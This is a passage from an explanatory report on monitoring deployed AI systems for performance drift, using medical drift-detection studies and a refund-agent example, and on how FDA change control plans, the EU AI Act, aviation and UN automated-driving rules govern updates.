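judge's failure rate on unreviewed cases + (human rate − judge's rate on reviewed cases)

Suppose the judge flags 8% of 1,000 unreviewed conversations as failures. In another 100 conversations, staff identify 5% as failures and the judge flags 9%. The judge evidently overstates the failure rate by four percentage points, so the corrected estimate for the 1,000 conversations is 4%.

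This also gives some protection against changes in the judge. If the same judge scores both groups of conversations in a given week, fresh human labels correct for its current bias. If the judge gets worse, the estimate becomes less precise but not systematically wrong.

Adding model labels to human labels gives a modest gain in detection speed. Zhang and colleagues monitored a small model as the questions it received became harder, using one human label and 15 model labels at each step. The average error rate passed its limit at step 280. Their method raised an alarm at about step 500, compared with 530 for human labels alone. With GPT-4.1 as the judge, the alarm came at about step 450. In a separate image test, a method that used no human labels raised no alarm.

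### What drift alarms have found in medicine

Medicine has some of the best field evidence on drift, because hospitals keep long records and eventually learn what happened to their patients.

A drift detector can correctly flag a change in the data even when the model's performance has not fallen. Kore and colleagues studied 239,235 chest X-rays from a three-site hospital system in Ontario, taken before and after COVID-19 arrived. A detector that combined the images with the classifier's outputs detected the first wave after a delay, but the classifier's overall discrimination hardly changed. Overall scores can, however, hide changes in performance on individual diseases. When the researchers artificially changed the share of patients from two hospital sites, the average scores changed by less than 3%, while scores for some diseases changed more.

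Other alarms have coincided with worse performance. *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts* (Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues, 2025) examined a model that predicted deaths in hospital within two weeks, using records of 143,049 patients at seven Toronto hospitals. The monitor applied MMD to the model's outputs and needed no labels. It detected changes in how often one hospital ordered two blood tests. The model's discrimination fell by 0.12 for patients with respiratory diseases and, after one of these changes, by 0.26 for patients with diseases of the nervous system. The monitor found no shift when two hospitals switched to a more sensitive version of a third blood test.

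The researchers chose these events beforehand as likely threats. Their results show that such a monitor can find harmful changes, but not how many of its alarms on ordinary days would be triggered by harmless ones.

Badea and colleagues compared two monitors for X-ray classifiers by altering the images in 30 ways, such as blurring or darkening them. A monitor of the classifiers' internal representation of the images raised an alarm in 97% of cases, and a monitor of the classifiers' outputs did so in 52%. The team then changed the internal values in directions that could not affect any output. In all six of these tests, the first monitor raised an alarm and the second did not.

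The size of the change in the internal values predicted a worsening of the Brier score no better than guessing the average, while changes in the output probabilities predicted it with less than half the error. For two other measures of harm, including discrimination, the internal values were the best predictor. The classifiers fell short of the quality the team had required, but two better ones reproduced the result with the six harmless changes. An operator should therefore monitor outputs as well as inputs, and decide which kind of harm matters before choosing the measure.

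A fall in measured performance can be misread. *Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm* (Kolla, Linn and colleagues, 2025) examines an algorithm that estimates the risk of hospitalisation or death within 90 days for more than 5 million US veterans. Among the tenth of patients with the highest scores, the share who were hospitalised or died fell from 18.3% for the 2016 scores to 14.3% for the 2020 scores, which meant an estimated 18,288 more false positives. Performance did not decline significantly before the pandemic.

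The algorithm still ranked patients almost as well as before. It caught about 48% of those who were later hospitalised or died in both years, but the share of all veterans with these outcomes fell from 3.8% to 3.0%. If a system always flags a tenth of the population and catches 48% of the cases, the share of flagged patients who are true cases must then fall to about 14%. This probably explains why the drift was no smaller when Kolla and colleagues retrained the algorithm without the inputs that had changed. Flagging fewer people would be a more direct remedy.

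### Monitoring agents

An agent can reach an acceptable result through a faulty process. Pan and colleagues list failures of the agent's working loop in which each output looks plausible by itself, such as trusting stale memory, skipping a check, retrying without limit or escalating too late. A monitor that scores only the final result, such as a refund, would miss all of these. Pan and colleagues want the operator to log tool calls, memory and whether each gate allowed or blocked an action.

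A failure count also needs a suitable denominator, which Pan and colleagues call exposure. It might be tasks, hours of work or tool calls. Suppose 1% of the refund agent's tool calls fail, and an update raises the number of calls per conversation from two to three. The failure rate per call is unchanged, but the shop now sees 15 failed calls a day instead of 10. The shop needs the rate per conversation to see how customers are affected, and the rate per call to find a faulty tool. Pan and colleagues add that incident reports without an exposure figure can help to classify causes but cannot be used to calculate a rate.

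Agent failures tend to cluster, because one changed data format or one wrong note in memory can affect many tasks. A monitor designed for independent failures will then raise too many false alarms. The shop can reduce these by counting same-day failures with the same cause as one event, though it should also record how many customers they affected.

Memory makes it harder to keep a baseline, since an agent's behaviour can change while its model and instructions stay the same. If the refund agent saved a note that gift orders need no photograph, later decisions might follow it. Running the saved requests once with an empty memory and once with a copy of the live memory would show whether memory had changed the agent's decisions. For agents that change their own configuration, Pan and colleagues recommend treating every change the agent keeps as a new version that needs testing.

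These proposals are engineering advice and have much less field evidence behind them than the medical studies. Rao and colleagues also found practical obstacles. Logs are scattered across many systems, and monitoring long tasks is expensive. Some effects of agents appear only after a long delay. Activity logs may contain personal data that a company cannot legally share. Practitioners also asked how often to monitor, and how to combine human reviewers with model judges when a service grows faster than its staff.

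### Responding to an alarm

One participant told NIST that it was unclear what to do once a monitor finds an anomaly. Before release, the shop should write down who receives an alarm, how soon they must look at it and what they may switch off without asking.

After an alarm, the shop should first check the measurement, because a new judge, a broken log or a different reviewer can trigger an alarm even if the AI's performance hasn't changed. If the measurement is sound, the shop should break the results down by kind of request and rerun the saved requests.

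| Saved requests | Live results | Likely cause | Response to consider |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | Worse | Customers or policy have changed | Narrow the envelope, then correct the instructions or retrain |
| Worse | Worse | The model, harness or tools have changed | Roll back |
| Worse | Unchanged | A fault on requests that are rare at present | Find the change before those requests become common |
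| Unchanged | Unchanged, but the inputs have moved | A harmless change so far | Review extra cases of the kinds that have grown |

After a policy change, the saved requests may pass only because their expected answers are out of date, so the shop has to correct those answers too.

Narrowing the envelope is often the quickest response. The agent in the earlier example fails on 2% of requests involving damaged goods, 8% involving changes of mind and 20% involving gifts. Under the new mix, it fails on 7.4% of requests overall. If staff handle all the gift requests, the agent's failure rate on the rest falls to about 4.3%, and staff get up to 100 more conversations a day.

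Rolling back helps when the shop or its provider caused the problem, but an older agent won't handle the new refund policy any better. Retraining is slower and can cause new regressions, but it can work. Subasri and colleagues found that updating their model whenever the monitor detected drift significantly improved its performance during the pandemic.

Some monitoring systems use limits and responses that are set in advance. *AEGIS* describes software for governing medical AI and demonstrates it on a model that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The software tests each new version of the model on the same 4,067 patients. It rejects any version that detects less than 65% of sepsis cases, and it raises an alarm when a separate drift score reaches 0.90. Setting limits in advance prevents people from explaining away a bad result, but someone still has to justify the values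 chosen.

Switching the system off must remain an option. *Automated Interpretation of Lung Sounds by Deep Learning in Children With Asthma* reports that hospital staff had to deactivate a widely used sepsis alert during the COVID-19 pandemic because it could not adapt to changes in the patient population.

Any response also changes the data that the monitor receives. Once staff take over gift requests, the agent's live failure rate falls even though the agent is no better at handling them. The shop should start a new live baseline for the narrower envelope and keep testing the agent on saved gift requests. It can return gift requests to the agent when the results on those tests and on a fresh sample are good enough.

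## Regulatory rules for operating limits and updates

The refund shop writes its own table of limits and decides when to retest its agent, but the maker of a medical device, an aircraft or a car usually has to satisfy a regulator on both. The main rules differ on who sets the limits, which changes need new approval and what monitoring they require afterwards.

| Rules | Who sets the limits | Changes that need fresh approval | Monitoring afterwards | Status in December 2026 |
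|---|---|---|---|---|
| US medical devices | The manufacturer proposes an intended use, and the regulator reviews it | Significant changes, unless an authorised plan covers them | Serious incidents, plus any duties attached to the plan | In force, with non-binding guidance on plans |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | The provider states an intended purpose | Substantial modifications, unless the provider planned them in the first assessment | Performance throughout the system's life | Main requirements start in December 2027 or August 2028 |
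| European aviation | The applicant declares an operational domain | Major design changes, and minor ones by a simpler route | Existing safety reporting, with AI monitoring proposed | AI specifications still a proposal |
| UN rules on automated driving | The rules set outer limits, and the manufacturer declares an ODD within them | Updates that affect an approved system | Safety-relevant incidents and gaps | In force where countries apply them |

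In every row, the developer drafts the limits because it knows best what it built and tested. The rules differ much more in how they treat updates.

### The FDA's change control plans

According to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices*, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) traditionally assesses a device at one point in time and expects it to stay largely the same. A significant change normally requires a new submission. In December 2022, Congress created an exception by adding section 515C to the main US law on medical devices. A manufacturer can now submit a predetermined change control plan with its device. If the FDA authorises both, the manufacturer can make the planned changes without a new submission.

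The FDA published its final guidance on predetermined change control plans for AI devices in December 2024. The current version is *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (August 2025). A plan has three parts.

1. The description of modifications lists each planned change and the performance the changed device should have.
2. The modification protocol specifies how the manufacturer will collect data, retrain, test and release each change, with pass marks set beforehand.
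3. The impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of the changes and explains how the tests control those risks.

The list of modifications has to be short. In *Predetermined Change Control Plans (PCCPs) for Medical Devices*, the law firm King & Spalding quotes a related FDA draft that calls for "only a few, specific modifications that can be verified and validated".

FDA's *Final Guidance* (2025), a webinar transcript, describes how a manufacturer should check each update. The manufacturer first checks whether the plan lists the change, then whether the change followed the protocol and met the pass marks. If so, the manufacturer documents the change and releases it. Otherwise, the ordinary rules apply, and they usually require a new submission.

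Plans are optional, but a manufacturer that uses an authorised plan must follow it. The FDA says that departing from the plan would generally make the device "adulterated and misbranded", which can lead to seizure or a court order. The guidance also covers devices that retrain themselves automatically, but according to *AEGIS*, manufacturers generally lock their devices after authorisation.

### An update made under a plan

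IMVARIA's Fibresolve software helps doctors diagnose idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a scarring disease of the lungs. The first version used only CT scans. The second adds another neural network that also takes the patient's age, sex and lung capacity. When those data are missing, the software uses the first version.

In *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System for the Non-Invasive Diagnosis*, Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues (2026) ran both versions of the diagnostic system on the same 300 patients, 83 of whom had the disease. The new version had to show a sensitivity (the share of diseased patients it detects) above 30% and a specificity (the share of other patients it correctly clears) above 80%. The data also had to rule out a drop of more than 10 percentage points from the first version on either measure.

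| Measure | First version | Second version | Difference in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 41.0% (34 of 83) | 44.6% (37 of 83) | +3.6 (−1.2 to +9.1) |
| Specificity | 86.6% (188 of 217) | 88.0% (191 of 217) | +1.4 (−0.5 to +3.7) |

Both intervals stay well above −10, so the update passed. Whether the new version is better is less clear. The two versions disagreed on ten patients and, judging by the totals, the new one was correct for eight of them and the old one for two. If the versions were equally good, a split at least that uneven would occur about 11% of the time. On the thin-slice scans that Fibresolve is meant for, the new version detected the disease in 23 of the 40 patients who had it, and the old one in 22.

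The team includes IMVARIA staff. Data from the same 300 patients also supported the first authorisation. Neither version was trained on that data, but it will provide weaker evidence if the company reuses it for every later update, as with the refund shop's saved requests.

### How many devices have a plan

*Use and public reporting of predetermined change control plans* (Dabek, Bourgeois and colleagues, 2026) identified 794 AI devices that the FDA authorised from 2023 to 2025, of which 43 (5.4%) had such plans. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* gives a much higher share for 2024 alone, 28 of 168 devices (16.7%).

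Inconsistencies in the public records partly explain such differences. *Evaluating Transparency of Predetermined Change Control Plans in FDA-Cleared Radiology AI Devices* found 34 radiology devices with plans up to April 2026. For nine of them, the FDA's database and the device's public summary disagreed, and the researchers had to resolve the conflicts by hand. At most 12 of the 34 fall outside 2025, yet the study of 2024 found 15 radiology devices with plans in that year. By any of these counts, most AI devices have no plan.

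The FDA recommends that the public summary describe the planned modifications, the tests and the required performance, according to *Predetermined Change Control Plans*, a review of the guiding principles. Dabek and colleagues checked plans for four elements, namely the modifications, a protocol, a plan for notifying users and an impact assessment. *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (Eglovitch, 2026) reports that 90% of the plans in their study publicly listed the modifications, 83% reported a protocol and about 72% covered all four elements.

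The radiology review scored how much detail the public record gave about each device's protocol. The average was 5 out of 8, and some devices scored 0. No summary described continuous performance monitoring or how much drift would trigger retraining. The confidential plans may contain both, but hospitals choosing between devices cannot see them.

According to *AEGIS*, the FDA's adverse event database can't capture a gradual decline in performance because such a decline is not a reportable event. However, Section 515C allows the FDA to require a manufacturer to give notice when a device stops working as intended under its plan. *From Bench to Bedside* notes that FDA draft guidance from 2025 also discusses monitoring for data drift.

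### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act puts its strictest requirements on high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants or act as safety components in certain products. Its nearest equivalent to an operational envelope is the "intended purpose". Article 3 defines this as the use the provider intends, including the context and conditions of use, as stated in the instructions, technical documentation and sales material. A provider that advertises a use it hasn't tested therefore adds that use to the system's intended purpose.

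Article 15 requires the system to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to perform consistently in these respects throughout its life. "Consistently" means that the system must maintain this level over time, not that repeated runs must give the same result. The Act does not specify a required accuracy figure, but the provider must state the system's accuracy in the instructions.

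Under Article 43, a "substantial modification" requires a new conformity assessment, the procedure that checks whether a system meets the Act's requirements. Article 3 limits the term to changes that the provider did not plan in the first assessment and that either affect compliance or alter the intended purpose. For systems that continue to learn in use, Article 43 excludes changes that the provider determined in advance and documented.

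A hypothetical tool ranks applicants for warehouse jobs. If the provider's first assessment covers retraining every three months, with set tests and pass marks, a retrained version that passes needs no new assessment. If the provider starts selling the tool for choosing which staff to dismiss, the tool needs a new assessment because its intended purpose has changed.

*Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* notes that the Act doesn't say how detailed the advance description must be. "We will retrain when performance falls" might be enough for retraining to count as a planned change, or the authorities might require something as specific as an FDA plan. The new assessment is also less demanding than it sounds, because the provider carries it out itself for most uses outside regulated products, including recruitment.

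Article 72 requires the provider to collect and analyse data on the system's performance for as long as it is in use. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) dropped the idea of a compulsory template for the monitoring plan. Instead, the European Commission must publish guidance that includes a voluntary template by 2 September 2027.

The same regulation, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the main requirements, including Article 15, because the technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The requirements had been due to apply from 2 August 2026. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as recruitment and education, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products. Articles 43 and 72 were not postponed, but they have little effect until the high-risk classification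 applies.

Systems on the market before those dates can stay there under a grace period as long as their design remains unchanged, and providers can market further units of the same model. A significant design change ends the exemption. The exemption protects existing customers, but it also gives providers a reason to avoid updating an old system, even when an update would make it safer.

### Aircraft and cars

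The AI Act mostly leaves aircraft and cars to their own safety laws, which are to take its requirements into account. For aviation, EASA responded on 10 November 2025 by publishing NPA 2025-07, a notice of proposed amendment that sets out detailed specifications for trustworthy AI, and opening a three-month consultation. The notice covers AI that assists people or works with them, and models built by supervised or unsupervised learning.

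NPA 2025-07 is a general framework. According to Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*, a second proposal, due in 2026, was to add the framework to the rules for particular parts of aviation. In June 2026, EASA (2026) released a draft of the third issue of its AI concept paper for comment until 12 August. The draft adds reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and advanced automation, in which the human may be remote or absent. It is guidance, separate from the second proposal. In September, EASA (2026) presented a list of its recent work to Asian and Pacific aviation authorities, and the list did not include the second proposal.

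That presentation also suggests questions for an authority to ask an applicant, such as where the intended operational domain ends, what the system should not be used for, and how the applicant will detect drift, misuse and declining performance. For now, changes to an AI component in a certified aircraft follow the ordinary rules, under which EASA approves major design changes and an approved design organisation can often approve minor ones.

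Automated driving has firmer rules. UN Regulation No. 157 covers systems that keep a car in its lane while the driver does something else. It allows them only on roads without pedestrians or cyclists, where a physical barrier separates the two directions of traffic. The maximum speed was originally 60 km/h and has been 130 km/h since 2023. Each manufacturer declares narrower conditions for its own system. When the car is about to leave those conditions, it must ask the driver to take over, and it must stop if the driver does not respond.

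UN Regulation No. 156 requires vehicle manufacturers to have a certified process for managing software updates. Before each update, the manufacturer must assess whether the new software affects anything the authorities approved. If it does, the manufacturer goes back to the approval authority, which can extend the old approval or require a new one. Otherwise, the manufacturer records its reasons and releases the update. An identification number links the approved software to the vehicle. Unlike the FDA, the authority does not agree to a list of future changes.

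The United States has no equivalent approval, because federal law lets manufacturers certify their own vehicles. Some states also require permits. In California, a company states its ODD in its permit application and needs approval to widen it. The state can also narrow an ODD, as it did in November 2026, when Waymo had to stop driving on freeways.

### When small changes add up

There are good reasons to approve changes in advance. If nobody is allowed to update a device, it performs worse as patients and equipment change, and a new submission for each correction takes time. *Regulating digital surgery to balance safety and innovation*, a white paper from a surgeons' society, warns that without well-designed plans, regulation could delay improvements that would help patients. A plan also makes the manufacturer commit to the criteria for passing an update before seeing any results.

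The main objection is that a series of permitted changes can produce a device that nobody reviewed. *FDA-Regulated AI-Enabled Medical Devices With Pediatric Indications* raises this concern about algorithms that keep learning. Whether this happens depends largely on what each new version must be compared with.

Suppose a device starts with a sensitivity of 41% and loses three points with every update. If the margin of error is about five points, as it was for Fibresolve, each update could be up to eight points worse than the version before it, so it passes a test that allows a 10-point loss. After three updates, sensitivity is down to 32%. The device could then be 14 points worse than the original, and would fail the same test if compared with it.

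A fixed minimum can be even stricter. To show a sensitivity above 30% at the usual 5% significance level, a version of Fibresolve would have to detect at least 33 of the 83 diseased patients, and the first version detected 34. If IMVARIA applies this threshold to all 300 patients, as the study suggests, a version whose sensitivity fell by three percentage points would fail immediately.

The FDA has partly anticipated the objection. The impact assessment must consider the planned changes both individually and together, and the manufacturer must give reasonable assurance that the changed device will be as safe and effective as the unchanged one. Competitors often get clearance by showing that their device is equivalent to an existing one. Section 515C requires them to use the existing device as it was before any changes under the plan, so a device that has gradually become worse can't serve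 as the baseline for a new one.

These safeguards cover only what the plan measures. Fibresolve's update changed the result for 10 of 300 patients. Ten such updates could change the result for up to 100 of them, a third, while sensitivity and specificity stayed the same. Doctors who had learned when to trust the original version would be relying on outdated experience. A plan could prevent this by also limiting how many results may differ from those of the original version. The AI Act has no explicit rule for adding up planned changes, so the detail of the provider's first assessment matters even more under the Act.

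### The fit with general-purpose models

All these rules work best when one company defines the use, tests the system and controls the updates. A general-purpose model has no single use, and a company that rents one, like the refund shop, does not control its updates.

A manufacturer might build a diagnostic device on a rented language model. Its change control plan could list "move to the provider's next model" and fix the tests beforehand, but it could not describe what the next model will do differently. That is hard to reconcile with the FDA's request for a few specific changes. If the provider alters the model without notice, the device may also change significantly before the manufacturer can test it or submit an application. Such a manufacturer needs to hold the model's weights itself or have a contract that gives it control over versions and enough time to replace one.

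The AI Act handles open-ended use more sensibly by attaching the high-risk requirements to the application. An employer that turns a general chatbot into a tool for ranking job applicants becomes the provider of a high-risk system, and must define the system's purpose and show that it works. The model's provider must keep its documentation up to date for companies that build on the model, but the Act does not require it to keep an old version running for them.

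The European Union divides supervision in a similar way. The Commission alone supervises general-purpose models, and its AI Office generally supervises applications whose developer belongs to the same corporate group as the model's developer. National authorities supervise most other applications. If an update to a rented model makes the employer's ranking tool worse, the employer answers to a national authority that has no power over the company that updated it.

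Aviation has postponed the problem. NPA 2025-07 leaves generative AI for a later extension of the framework.

The refund agent needs no approval under any of these rules, because it is not a medical device or a vehicle and handling refunds is not a high-risk use under the AI Act. The shop could still write a one-page change plan. It might let staff reword the instructions or adopt a new pinned version of the model, as long as the result passes the regression suite and performs no worse than the agent that first went live. Raising the $200 limit, adding a tool or accepting requests in Spanish would change the envelope and require new tests and the owner's signature.
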